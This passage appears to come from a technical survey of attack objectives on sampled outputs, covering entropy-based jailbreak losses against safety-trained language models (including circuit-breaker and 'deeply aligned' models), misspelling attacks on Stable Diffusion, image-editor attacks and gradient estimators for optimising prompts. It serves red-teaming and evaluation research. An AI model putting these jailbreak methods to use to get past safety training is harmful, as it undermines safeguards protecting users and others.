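They also sent 313 harmful requests, without any attack, to several models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of them, but for 74%, the judge flagged at least one of 10,000 sampled answers as harmful. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to flag most requests at least once, so some of the 74% may be the judge's mistakes.

Users send different queries, so a deployment has many success probabilities, p_1 to p_n. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish three ways to combine them:

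- the worst-query risk, which is the largest p_i;
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries with p_i above some threshold;
- the aggregate risk, 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), which is the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers each query once.

Aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query succeeds, can differ greatly from worst-query risk, the highest chance for any single query. Suppose a deployment receives a thousand queries. If one has a 50% chance of success and the rest have none, both risks are 50%. If each has a 0.07% chance, the aggregate risk is still about 50%, but the worst-query risk is 0.07%. Blocking a single query would eliminate the risk in the first case but barely reduce it in the second. An attack that searches for one very effective input tests worst-query risk and could easily miss a small risk spread across many queries.

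### Distance from the clean distribution

All the objectives so far need a judge to check outputs for a specified property. A tester who only wants to know whether a typo changes a model's behaviour can instead search for typos that maximise a distance D between the output distributions with and without the typo. This is the counterpart of an untargeted attack on a classifier. For image generators, testers can estimate such a distance from two sets of samples.

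A larger distance doesn't necessarily mean a worse failure, so a judge has to check what changed. In the red ball example, a typo that turned the grass from bright to dark green in every picture could move the distribution further than one that removed the ball from a tenth of them, depending on which image features D compares.

### Entropy: making the first token less predictable

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Beyer and colleagues propose it as an attack objective for testers who will draw many samples. The attack changes the prompt to make the model's first token as unpredictable as possible. Let p_i be the probability of token i as the first token of the answer, and S the set of allowed tokens. The attack first rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 over the allowed tokens, and then minimises the negative entropy:

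q_i = p_i / Σ p_j, summed over j in S

L(x) = −H(q) = Σ q_i log q_i, summed over i in S

The entropy H is 0.11 when three allowed tokens have probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and reaches its maximum of 1.10 when all three are equally likely. The restriction to S excludes control tokens, such as the end-of-text marker. Without this restriction, the attack could raise the entropy by making the model more likely to stop before writing anything.

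This loss does not refer to harm and needs no target text or judge. The model computes q before generating any tokens. The loss can work because a safety-trained model usually puts most of the first token's probability on the start of a refusal, and the first few tokens strongly influence the rest, as Qi and colleagues found.

Suppose 99% of answers start as refusals and stay harmless, while a fifth of the rest are harmful. Each sample then has a 0.2% chance of success, which gives a 10% chance of success within 50 samples. If the attack spreads out the first token so that only 80% of answers start as refusals, the chance per sample rises to 4%, and the chance within 50 samples rises to 87%. A tester who draws one sample will still usually see a refusal.

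However, entropy isn't a consistent loss. A prompt that splits the probability between two ways of starting a refusal has higher entropy than one that always produces the same refusal, but is no more dangerous. At maximum entropy, every allowed token would be equally likely, so most answers would start with nonsense.

Beyer and colleagues compared entropy with the affirmative-response loss on 100 harmful requests, using the GCG search for both and sampling at temperature 0.7. In each cell, the first number is the success rate with the affirmative-response loss and the second is the rate with entropy:

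| Model | 5 steps, 50 samples | 250 steps, 50 samples | 250 steps, 1 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% / 64% | 79% / 84% | 37% / 29% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% / 56% | 87% / 79% | 20% / 6% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 4% / 5% | 52% / 55% | 4% / 1% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7% / 3% | 11% / 7% | 2% / 1% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy attack was clearly ahead after five steps when the tester drew 50 samples. After 250 steps, its lead had shrunk to five requests out of 100, too few to say which loss is better. With a single sample, the entropy attack was behind, so a tester who drew only one would have concluded that it was the weaker attack. One would expect this dependence on the number of samples from a loss that spreads the outputs out.

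The result doesn't fully carry over to the other models. On Gemma, the affirmative-response loss had overtaken entropy by step 250, even with 50 samples. Qi and colleagues trained the "deeply aligned" Llama 2 to recover from harmful openings. Beyer and colleagues suggest that entropy gets past this training because it leads to openings the training didn't cover. But the affirmative-response loss did nearly as well on this model, so the results give little support to that explanation.

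The entropy loss was weakest on the model with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce meaningless text when it encounters unsafe content. After 250 steps, the entropy loss reached only 7%, against 11% for the affirmative-response loss. This may be because the entropy loss changes only the first token, and the defence can still act after that. Beyer and colleagues also tried applying the loss to more tokens, but this did not improve the results and sometimes made the answers incoherent.

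After 250 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy loss produced relatively more answers with scores between 0.2 and 0.4, too low to count as successes, while the affirmative-response loss produced more high scores. Harmful answers from the entropy loss began more like the model's answers to harmless requests, whereas the affirmative-response loss often made the model recite the target opening. Since the entropy loss makes faster progress at the start, Beyer and colleagues suggest starting with it and then switching to the affirmative-response loss, but they didn't test this.

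Raising the temperature is a simpler way to get more varied outputs without changing the prompt. However, it flattens the distribution of every token, so the text soon stops making sense. When Beyer and colleagues sent the unaltered requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate peaked at a temperature of about 1 and then dropped sharply. Sampling alone reached 46% with 50 samples, while the entropy attack reached 84% after 250 steps. With 1,000 samples, sampling alone still reached only 65%, and 61% to 71% in a separate set of runs at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. The 250 optimisation steps gave the entropy attack an advantage, but it had already reached 64% with five steps and 50 samples.

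Defenders can optimise entropy in the opposite direction. Scholten and colleagues trained a model to forget certain facts while minimising the entropy of its token predictions on questions about them. The answers to those questions became less varied, and repeated sampling recovered less of the information. To keep the model's other answers varied, they slightly raised the entropy on questions about material it was meant to remember.

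## Measuring how far an attack shifts the distribution of images

The 2023 attack by Gao and colleagues on Stable Diffusion picks typos by how far they move the output distribution, so nobody has to name the failure in advance. For an original prompt x, it looks for the misspelled prompt x′ that maximises

D(p(y|x′), p(y|x)), with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance between the two prompts, and ε is the largest change allowed. The attack estimates D, the distance between the two output distributions, from a batch of images for each prompt.

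They tried four ways of computing D: the maximum mean discrepancy, two approximations to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a t-test. All four first pass each image through a pretrained network that turns it into a list of numbers, called its features.

### Maximum mean discrepancy by hand

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs a kernel, which is a function k that gives the similarity of two images. Gao and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the images' feature vectors. This is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Call the images from the original prompt clean and those from the misspelled prompt attacked. Then

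MMD² = (average k within the clean batch) + (average k within the attacked batch) − 2 × (average k between the batches)

If the typo changes nothing, images from different batches are about as alike as images from the same batch, and the terms nearly cancel.

Real features have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the clean batch has two images with features at 0 and 60 degrees, and the attacked batch has two with features at 60 and 120 degrees. The clean batch has four ordered pairs, counting each image paired with itself. Their similarities are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75. The attacked batch has the same average. The four pairs between the batches have similarities of 0.5, −0.5, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.375. So MMD² = 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.75.

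Gao and colleagues leave out the clean-batch term because no typo can affect it. The omission is harmless when the search compares typos for one prompt, but a tester comparing different prompts needs all three terms, as in the version in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

### What the cosine kernel can't detect

With this kernel, MMD² can be computed more simply as the squared distance between the two batches' mean feature vectors, where each vector is scaled to length 1 before averaging. It therefore depends only on the two means. In the example, the clean mean is (0.75, 0.433) and the attacked mean is (0, 0.866), and the squared distance between them is again 0.75.

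Two very different distributions can therefore have a distance of zero. Suppose half the clean images have features at +60 degrees and half at −60 degrees, while three quarters of the attacked images have features at 0 degrees and one quarter at 180 degrees. The clean mean is (0.5, 0), and the attacked mean is ((1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4, 0), which is also (0.5, 0). The MMD is zero even though no attacked image has the same features as any clean one, so a search that used the MMD would discard the typo. Something similar could happen if a typo made the grass too dark in half the images and too pale in the other half.

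Switching to the Gaussian kernel exp(−|u − v|²/2), where u and v are the two feature vectors, fixes this example and gives an MMD² of 0.27 for the same images. With enough samples, this version goes to zero only if the two batches have identical feature distributions. It also requires choosing the width of the Gaussian, and it still can't detect a change that the features don't capture.

The squared mean also gives little weight to rare failures. Suppose the red-ball typo changes only how often the ball appears, while the average appearance of images with a ball, and of those without, stays the same. MMD² is then proportional to the square of the change in frequency. The squared change is 0.53², or 0.28, for a fall from 93% to 40%, and 0.0001 for a fall from 93% to 92%. The second fall is 53 times smaller, but its effect on MMD² is about 2,800 times smaller. Estimating the success probability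 is more suitable for a tester who worries about one bad image in a hundred.

### The bias from comparing images with themselves

Every image has a similarity of 1 with itself. In a batch of N images, N of the N² pairs are of this kind, and they raise the within-batch averages. If the typo does nothing at all, the expected value of MMD² is

2(1 − |m|²)/N

where m is the mean feature vector of the distribution. For the clean distribution at +60 and −60 degrees, |m|² is 0.25, so two batches of 15 images from the same prompt would differ by 0.1 on average.

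To remove the bias, the tester averages only over pairs of different images. In the first worked example, this lowers both within-batch averages from 0.75 to 0.5 and the estimate from 0.75 to 0.25. Although a squared distance is never negative, sampling noise can make the corrected estimate negative when the true value is small.

Gao and colleagues' formula includes the self-comparisons. If every typo gets the same number of images, most of the bias is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the ranking. The rest slightly favours typos whose images are more varied. For example, two typos might have the same true distance from the clean images but different values of |m′|², 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second, where m′ is the mean feature vector of the attacked images. With 15 images each, the second typo's estimate will be 0.02 higher on average. The bias matters more when the search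 stops at a fixed value of D, as it did in their main experiments, because a smaller batch reaches that value more easily.

### Two approximations through CLIP

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over attacked images, of

log p(y|x′) − log p(y|x)

The measure is large when the misspelled prompt often produces images that the correct prompt would rarely produce. The tester can't compute the probability of an image under either prompt. For the correct prompt, Gao and colleagues replace this probability with a constant times e(y, x), the similarity that the image-text network CLIP assigns to the image and the prompt. This is a strong assumption, although they call it mild, because CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. A crude drawing of a red ball may fit the caption very well even though the generator would almost never produce it.

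The term log p(y|x′) is harder to estimate, because its average measures how concentrated the attacked images are, which can't be determined from a few images. The attack therefore uses a lower bound. For any distribution q, the average of log p(y|x′) over attacked images is at least the average of log q(y), so the attack can push up the divergence by raising the bound. The two KL objectives differ only in q.

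One takes q from CLIP's similarity between the image and the misspelled prompt. If h(y) is CLIP's image feature and g(x) its text feature, the objective becomes, up to a constant factor,

(average h(y) over attacked images) · (g(x′) − g(x))

This value depends directly on the misspelled prompt through g(x′). As Gao and colleagues point out, the search can raise it by finding a typo that CLIP's text encoder represents wrongly, without making the images any worse.

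The other KL objective takes q from a stock of common captions c:

average over attacked images of [log Σ exp(e(y, c)) − e(y, x)], with the sum over the stock

An image scores highly if it clearly shows something that people write captions about, but not what the original prompt asked for. If the stock includes the original prompt, the bracket equals −log of the probability CLIP assigns to that prompt when choosing a caption for the image. The objective is then an ordinary classification loss, averaged over a batch of images. It no longer includes the misspelled text, so the search can improve it only by changing the images.

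### A t-test on one score

Statisticians have long had tests for whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution, and such tests work best in one dimension. Gao and colleagues reduce each image to one number, its CLIP similarity to the original prompt, and use the t statistic as the objective. With N images in each batch it is

t = (clean average − attacked average) / √((s² + s′²)/N)

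where s and s′ are the standard deviations of the clean and attacked scores. They report that the t-test gave a higher success rate than other two-sample tests.

The choice of score determines what kind of typo the attack finds. A score for image quality would lead the search to typos that produce ugly pictures, while similarity to the prompt leads it to typos that produce pictures that don't match the prompt. A typo that turned the grass a different green would barely change the similarity score, although it might change the MMD a lot.

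Dividing by the spread can favor a typo that lowers every score slightly over one that lowers some scores a lot. Suppose the clean scores average 27 with a standard deviation of 2, and two typos each lower the average to 24. Typo A lowers every image's score by 3 points, while typo B lowers 30% of the scores by 10 points and doesn't change the rest. With 15 images per batch, t is about 4.1 for A and 2.2 for B, because B's scores are more spread out. The search therefore keeps A, even though A's images may all still show a slightly worse red ball and B may remove the ball from 30% of its images.

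### The search for a typo

The attack treats the generator as a black box and changes one word at a time. It first deletes each word of the prompt in turn, generating a batch of images and computing D for each deletion. The word whose removal gives the largest D counts as the most important. The attack then picks a random character in that word and makes a random small edit, such as swapping or deleting a letter. It repeats this to get five misspelled prompts, generates a batch of images for each, and keeps the prompt with the largest D. If that isn't enough, it moves on to the next word.

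For the ten-word prompt about the red ball, ranking the words takes ten batches of images, and each word after that takes five. Gao and colleagues subtract the number of words from the query count when they discuss efficiency, which leaves fewer than ten queries for most sets of prompts. But each query is a whole batch of images, and the ranking batches take as much computation as any others. An experiment on 100 prompts, with one kind of error and one objective, took about three days on one A100 graphics processor, or 43 minutes per prompt.

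The search seems worthwhile. When the team misspelled important words by hand, the images often stayed correct. The standard attacks they tried, which swap whole words, changed the request itself, for example by replacing the ball with a field.

### What the experiments found

Gao and colleagues first compared the objectives on 50 prompts written by ChatGPT and 50 human image captions, misspelling anywhere from none to all of the words. They measured each result by its CLIP score, the similarity between the images and the original prompt on a scale up to 100, averaged over 15 images. On the ChatGPT prompts, when fewer than half the words were changed, typos and look-alike characters chosen using MMD, the t-test or the caption-stock KL lowered the score more than twice as fast as random errors. The KL objective containing the misspelled prompt did about as badly as random errors, which fits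 the flaw in its formula. MMD and the t-test did best overall, with the t-test ahead of MMD on the human captions.

In the main experiment, the attack stopped once D passed a threshold. On 100 ChatGPT prompts, using typos and the t-test, it lowered the CLIP score from 27.61 to 23.21 with an average of about three character edits. Three people also rated how well the images fitted the original prompt. The attack counted as a success if the rating dropped by more than one point, and it succeeded on 84.34% of prompts. That figure excludes prompts whose rating rose by more than one point, so the true rate is somewhat lower.

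As an average, the drop of 4.4 points in the CLIP score says little about how often the attack works on a given prompt.

### One image or fifteen?

Gao and colleagues compared the t-test with an objective that used the CLIP similarity of a single definite image. On 20 prompts from each of the two sources, the t-test lowered the CLIP score more.

Sampling noise explains much of this. Suppose one typo lowers the average CLIP score by 4 points and another by 2, and individual images vary with a standard deviation of 3. A search that generates one independent image for each typo will pick the weaker typo 32% of the time. With 15 images each, that falls to about 3%. Using the same seed for both typos would reduce the noise, but the search would then pick the typo that works better for that seed, which may not be the one that works better on average.

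The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the t-test itself. Averaging the CLIP scores would remove the same noise, but the team did not test this. They also did not give both methods the same total number of images. A single-image search could try 75 typos in the time it takes to generate 15 images for each of five typos, which might make up for some of its mistakes. The result is good evidence for generating several images per candidate, but weaker evidence for using any particular distance between distributions.

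### The choice of image features

A distance between feature distributions is only as good as the features. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025), which studies how to steal prompts from finished images, compares latents, the compressed representations in which Stable Diffusion generates images. It reports a median squared difference of about 1 between latents when only the seed changed, but about 0.25 when the seed stayed the same and the style words in the prompt changed. Ordinary variation between seeds could therefore easily hide an attack's effect on the latents. CLIP features are better suited to a search for missing objects because they are meant to capture what a picture shows.

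But the search, the evaluation and Stable Diffusion 1.5 all use CLIP. The search used the CLIP model ViT-L/14, and the evaluation used ViT-L/14-336, which has the same design but takes larger images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with ViT-L/14's text encoder, as *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes. If the search found images that ViT-L/14 scores wrongly, ViT-L/14-336 would probably score them wrongly too.

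The danger is smaller here than in attacks that run for hundreds of steps, because the attacker can't edit the pixels and the search tries only a few misspellings per word. Human raters also judged that most attacks worked. Still, a tester who has only automatic scores should grade the images with a model from a different family. *Robustness in Both Domains* partly does this by attacking the generator's own text encoders and grading the images with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16.

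Gao and colleagues also checked whether their typos merely confuse the text encoder. When an attack targeted only the encoder, the images' fit fell by 0.21 points for each point of similarity lost between the original and altered prompts. When it targeted only the image-making process, the fit fell by 0.46 points, and their own objectives gave results in between. Part of that gap arises because the objective for the image-making process explicitly rewards keeping the two prompts similar.

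### Pushing the images towards a chosen attribute

An attacker may want to shift the images in a particular direction. *FoolSDEdit* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2024) attacks SDEdit, an image editor that turns a rough painting into a realistic picture. SDEdit adds noise to the painting and removes it with a diffusion model, so one painting can lead to many different faces. In the lead example, SDEdit generated 100 samples from a painting of a woman's face, and 10% of them showed men. After the attack, about 80% of the samples showed men, although the painting still looked like a woman's face.

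The objective is the average, over sampled images, of −log of the probability that a CLIP-based classifier gives to the target attribute. It depends on the whole output distribution but differs from the share of images that show the attribute. Suppose one altered painting produces images with target probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, half of each, and another always produces images with a probability of 0.3. The loss is 2.3 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so the second is better under this objective, even though the classifier assigns none of its images to the target.

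The lead example is far from typical. In a test on 120 paintings from each of two face collections, with 100 samples per painting, the attack raised the share of images with the target gender by 14 percentage points on CelebA and 20 on FFHQ. The intended gender still appeared in more than 70% of images for both collections.

Ordinary additive noise, which changes each pixel slightly, did much worse, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can't achieve the goal. They used changes in exposure and motion blur instead, in several layers, and had a search choose how to combine them. Their results for gender on CelebA allow a closer look:

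| Change to the painting | Average shift towards the target gender |
|---|---|
| Exposure and blur combined, several layers | 14.2 points |
| Blur, several layers | 7.4 points |
| Exposure, several layers | 7.3 points |
| Additive noise (Auto-PGD, a standard attack on classifiers) | 6.5 points |
| Exposure, one layer | 4.3 points |
| Blur, one layer | 2.9 points |

A single layer of exposure or blur did worse than the noise, so the advantage of natural-looking changes comes from stacking and combining them. On FFHQ, additive noise achieved only 4 points, compared with 20 for the full attack. The noise could change a pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, a bound that does not apply to exposure and blur in the same way. For those, the main check was whether the classifier still assigned the painting its original gender, which it did in 96% of cases on CelebA.

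The attack worked better in some directions than others. It shifted paintings of older faces 26 points towards young ones, but shifted paintings of young faces only 9 points towards older ones. Paintings of Black faces shifted 27 points towards white ones, compared with 6 points the other way. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the editor, which was trained on CelebA faces, already favours young and white faces. Someone who tested only one direction could badly misjudge the model's robustness.

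### What attacks have optimised since 2025

Several recent attacks on image and video generators guide their search with a quantity that takes less compute to calculate than a distance between distributions. *CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for characters that make the prompt's CLIP text features as different as possible from the original's, and generates no images until the search is over. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack lowered the CLIP score for short prompts naming an ImageNet class from 0.279 to 0.149, on a scale up to 1.

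Their comparison with older attacks shows that the loss still isn't consistent in the earlier sense, because moving the text features further doesn't always damage the images more. On long prompts, an attack called Auto-Attack lowered the similarity of the text features from 1 to 0.781, but the images' CLIP score rose from 0.318 to 0.331. On short prompts, it moved the text features further than a genetic search did but damaged the images less.

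For video, the link between text features and output may be weaker still. Li, Min and colleagues (*T2VAttack*, 2025) adapted a text-feature attack to four video generators and found that it lowered the fit between video and prompt by at most 3.3 points out of 100. On one generator, ModelScope, they also tested whether prompts whose text features moved further gave worse videos, and found a rank correlation between 0.01 and 0.08.

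Li and colleagues score the finished video, either by its fit to the prompt or by how much motion it contains. One of their attacks tries each of 64 words at the start of the prompt and keeps the one that gives the worst video. On ModelScope, this lowered the average fit from 81.1 to 56.0. The objective uses only one video per candidate prompt, and they don't report testing the chosen word across seeds.

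Some of the drop could be luck. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the worst of 64 videos from the same unaltered prompt would score about 12 points below average. If all 64 videos shared a seed, the chosen word might work on that starting noise and few others. A drop of 25 points is probably too large to be all luck, but the size of the real effect is uncertain.

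The obvious reason to use one video is that generating videos is slow. According to Li and colleagues, HunyuanVideo can take 50 minutes to generate a video at its highest quality, so trying 64 words on 15 seeds each would take more than a month at that setting. Testing only the winning word on 15 new seeds would take about half a day.

Artists and photographers also use attacks of this kind to protect their pictures from AI editing. They make a small change to a picture before publishing it, hoping that any edit will fail. *CAT* (2025) describes the usual objectives, which disturb the picture's latents or raise the model's error in predicting noise. That error is averaged over random noise, so the objective accounts for randomness, but it never scores a finished edit. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) mentions another approach, a single-output loss that pulls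 the edited picture towards one target image fixed in advance. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) finds that such protection can backfire by making the edit follow the editor's instructions more closely.

Attacks that seek harmful images usually rely on a judge to decide success, but their sampling rules differ. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) draws three images per prompt and counts a success if the judge flags at least one. A prompt with a 20% chance of success per image would pass this test 49% of the time. The choice of judge can matter even more than the sampling rule. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) uses strict criteria and judges calibrated against human labels. On current commercial generators, earlier attacks with reported success rates of up to about 30% fell to nearly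 zero under this evaluation.

Tests of defences have the same problem. *DiSCO* (2026) generates one image for each adversarial prompt, applies its defence only if a detector flags that image, and counts all other prompts as safe. Suppose each prompt succeeded 50% of the time. The detector would flag half the prompts. If the defended images started from new noise, half of those prompts would then produce safe images even if the defence did nothing, and the measured attack success rate would fall from 50% to 25%.

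Some papers repeat their tests with different seeds. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses six and reports success rates between 99.8% and 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so nearly every prompt must succeed on nearly every seed. These rates don't show how reliable a misspelled prompt would be, because this attack tampers with the model itself. A rate of 50% on all six seeds would be much harder to interpret, because half the prompts might always succeed, or every prompt might succeed half the time. Distinguishing these cases requires recording the results for each prompt separately.

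## Computing gradients when the output is sampled

The typo search by Gao and colleagues needs no gradients, because a word has few plausible misspellings. An attacker who can change every pixel of a picture, or every token of a long suffix, has far more options and needs a gradient to find promising ones. One forward and backward pass gives the exact gradient of a single-output loss, but the attacker usually has to use samples to estimate the gradient of an objective such as the expected score E[s(y)], and the obvious way of doing so fails.

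### Why the samples can't be treated as constants

Changing the input x changes the expected judge score E[s(y)] by changing how likely each output is. The average score of some sampled outputs is a good Monte Carlo estimate of E[s(y)], but its derivative with respect to x is zero, because the sampled outputs are fixed texts whose scores don't contain x. The average leaves out how the outputs' probabilities depend on x.

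For example, suppose a model succeeds with probability p = sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where the attacker controls a. The reward y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the expected reward is p, and its derivative with respect to a is p(1 − p). At a = 0, p is 0.5 and the derivative is 0.25. Ten draws might include six successes, for an average reward of 0.6. That average is a constant that doesn't contain a, so its derivative is 0, and it would still be 0 with a million draws.

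### The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, differentiates the probabilities instead:

∇E[s(y)] = ∇ Σ p(y|x) · s(y)

= Σ s(y) · ∇p(y|x)

= Σ p(y|x) · s(y) · ∇ log p(y|x)

= E[s(y) · ∇ log p(y|x)]

The second line moves the gradient inside the sum, where only p depends on x. The third uses the identity ∇ log p = ∇p / p, which makes the sum an expectation again. The attacker can then draw N outputs and average s(y) · ∇ log p(y|x) over them. (The "score" in the name is the statistician's term for ∇ log p and has nothing to do with the judge.)

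The attacker doesn't need to differentiate the judge's score, so the judge can be a black box or even a person. The attacker does need the gradient of log p(y|x), which can be computed exactly with white-box access to a language model. For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished image is intractable. But if the procedure adds fresh noise at every step, each step is a draw from a known Gaussian, and the attacker can use the probability of the whole sequence of noisy images instead.

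*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) explains when the derivation is valid. The probabilities must change smoothly with x, and x must not affect which outputs are possible. The paper gives an example where y is uniform between 0 and θ and the score is y. The mean is θ/2, so its derivative is 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2 because it misses the new outputs at the upper end as θ grows. The softmax gives every token some probability, so ordinary sampling from a language model meets the second condition. A decoder that discards unlikely tokens can violate it, since a small change to the input may bring a discarded token back.

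The derivation also assumes that the judge reads only the output. If the judge also sees the altered prompt, s depends on x and the gradient has an extra term, E[∇s].

### When success is rare

In the yes-or-no example, the derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure. Failures earn no reward, so one sample gives an estimate of 1 − p if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The estimate's average is the true gradient, p(1 − p), and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)³). At p = 0.01, the true gradient is 0.0099 and the standard deviation is 0.0985, about ten times as large.

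With four samples per step, the chance of no success is 0.99⁴, or 96%, and the estimated gradient is then exactly zero. Nearly all the other steps contain one success, which gives an estimate of about 0.25, or 25 times the true value. The attack therefore makes no progress for about 25 steps on average and then makes a large jump. Reducing the estimate's standard deviation to a tenth of the true gradient would take 9,900 samples per step.

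For a language model, even the rare jump may be of limited use, because it raises the probability of the one response that succeeded, and other harmful responses may have little in common with it. A judge that gives partial marks provides a signal more often but may reward useless compliance. An attacker can also add ready-made responses to the samples, as the attack in the next section does. By contrast, a single-output loss provides a gradient at every step, even if the model never produces the chosen text.

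### Baselines

Probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log p(y|x) is Σ ∇p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0. The attacker can therefore subtract any constant b, a baseline, from every score without changing the expected value of the estimate:

∇E[s(y)] = E[(s(y) − b) · ∇ log p(y|x)]

Suppose the judge gives 10 for a failure and 11 for a success, and p is 0.5. The true gradient is still 0.25, but the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate rises from 0.25 to 5.25. Subtracting the average score, 10.5, from each score reduces the standard deviation to zero.

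A running average of past scores is a common baseline. Mohamed and colleagues warn that it isn't the best choice and doesn't always reduce the variance. For instance, with rewards of 0 and 1 and p = 0.9, a baseline of 0.9 raises the standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.24.

Subtracting an average-score baseline also helps little when successes are rare. At p = 0.01, it lowers the standard deviation only from 0.0985 to 0.0975. A baseline of 0.99 would remove the noise completely, but only because the example has just two outcomes, so making failure less likely must make success more likely. A language model has many possible outputs, so making one refusal less likely may just make another refusal more likely.

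The baseline must not depend on the sample whose score it corrects. If the attacker subtracts the average score of all four samples in a batch, the gradient estimate will be a quarter too small on average. Averaging only the other three samples (a leave-one-out baseline) avoids this. If all four samples fail, both baselines are zero and so is the gradient estimate.

### The reparameterisation estimator

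The reparameterisation estimator needs a way to write each output as y = g(x, u), where g is a fixed function and u is random noise whose distribution doesn't depend on x. A Gaussian output with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), for example, is μ(x) + σ(x) · u, where u is standard Gaussian noise. For a diffusion model without fresh noise, u is the starting noise and g is the whole denoising procedure. Then

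∇E[s(y)] = ∇E[s(g(x, u))] = E[∇s(g(x, u))]

The first step only rewrites the output. The second moves the gradient inside the expectation, which works because x no longer affects the distribution of u. The attacker draws u, generates an output, and backpropagates from the score through the judge and the generator to the input.

This method doesn't need the probability of an output, so it suits image generators, but g and s must both be differentiable. A judge that outputs only yes or no has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use this estimator to maximize the success probability directly and has to maximize the average of a smooth score instead.

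Reparameterisation estimates are often much less noisy than score-function estimates. Suppose y is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the score is y. The derivative of the expected score with respect to μ is 1, and the reparameterisation estimator gives exactly 1 for every sample. The score-function estimator without a baseline has a standard deviation of 1.4 at μ = 0 and 10.1 at μ = 10.

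The reparameterisation estimator can be noisier than the score-function estimator when small changes in the output cause large changes in the score. In an example from Mohamed and colleagues, where the score is cos(5y), the reparameterisation estimator has a standard deviation of about 3.5, against 0.7 for the score-function estimator. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) warns of the same problem in time series, where a small early change can grow into a large one. A long denoising procedure could also have this problem.

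### Why tokens block it

Token sampling can also be written as a function of independent noise. In the yes-or-no example, u is a uniform draw between 0 and 1, and the outcome is a success if u is less than p. For almost any fixed u, a tiny change in p doesn't change the outcome, so the derivative is zero. It doesn't exist at the point where the outcome flips. Averaging the derivative over u therefore gives zero, but the true gradient is p(1 − p). The same happens when a model chooses among 50,000 tokens.

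*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves that for common discrete distributions, no weighting of the score's derivative is correct for every differentiable score. In the yes-or-no example, the true gradient depends on the difference between the scores at 0 and 1, but the estimator uses only the slopes at those two points. The score 3y² − 2y³ rises from 0 at y = 0 to 1 at y = 1 but is flat at both points, so any weighting of its slopes gives zero.

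A continuous relaxation replaces the random choice with something smooth. The Gumbel-Softmax method uses a blend of all the tokens, in which token i has the weight

exp((z_i + n_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + n_j)/τ)

Here z_i is the network's score for token i, n_i is random noise and τ is a temperature, separate from the decoder's. The gradient exists, but it is biased because it is the gradient of the expected score of blends of tokens, which the model never outputs. Lowering τ makes the blends more like single tokens, which reduces the bias but can increase the variance.

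A related method, the straight-through estimator, keeps the real token when computing the score and uses a smooth substitute only for the derivative. According to He and Wu, it is unbiased for linear scores.

The table shows what each estimator gives in the yes-or-no example at p = 0.01, where the true gradient is 0.0099:

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation, one sample |
|---|---|---|
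| Score-function, no baseline | 0.0099 | 0.0985 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.13 |
| Straight-through, reward written as y | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Straight-through, reward written as y² | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

At τ = 1, the Gumbel-Softmax estimate is nearly three times too large. At τ = 0.1, the bias almost disappears, but the estimate is noisier than the score-function estimate. The last two rows show the straight-through estimates for the rewards y and y². These rewards are the same for every possible answer, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but the estimate for y² is fifty times too small. This is because the straight-through estimate depends on the reward for answers between yes and no, even though such answers never occur.

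With a language model, the blend at one position becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up. Neither the model nor the judge was trained on blends. The estimators that He and Wu propose are exact for scores that are polynomials up to a chosen degree. They suit counts, such as the number of events in an hour, better than text, because a judge's score is not a simple polynomial in the tokens.

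### Reusing noise

An attacker who compares two inputs can use the same random numbers for both. If A and B are the scores of one output from each input, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose the CLIP scores of images from two prompts each have a standard deviation of 3. With separate seeds, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 4.2. If sharing a seed gives the scores a correlation of 0.8, that standard deviation falls to 1.9, and the attacker needs only a fifth as many images for the same precision. The benefit is likely to be smaller for text, because once two responses differ in one token, the remaining random numbers apply to different sentences. Mohamed and colleagues also show cases where reusing noise makes an estimate worse because the covariance is negative.

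Drawing new noise for each comparison avoids the earlier problem of finding an input that works only for one seed.

### Attacks on forecasters

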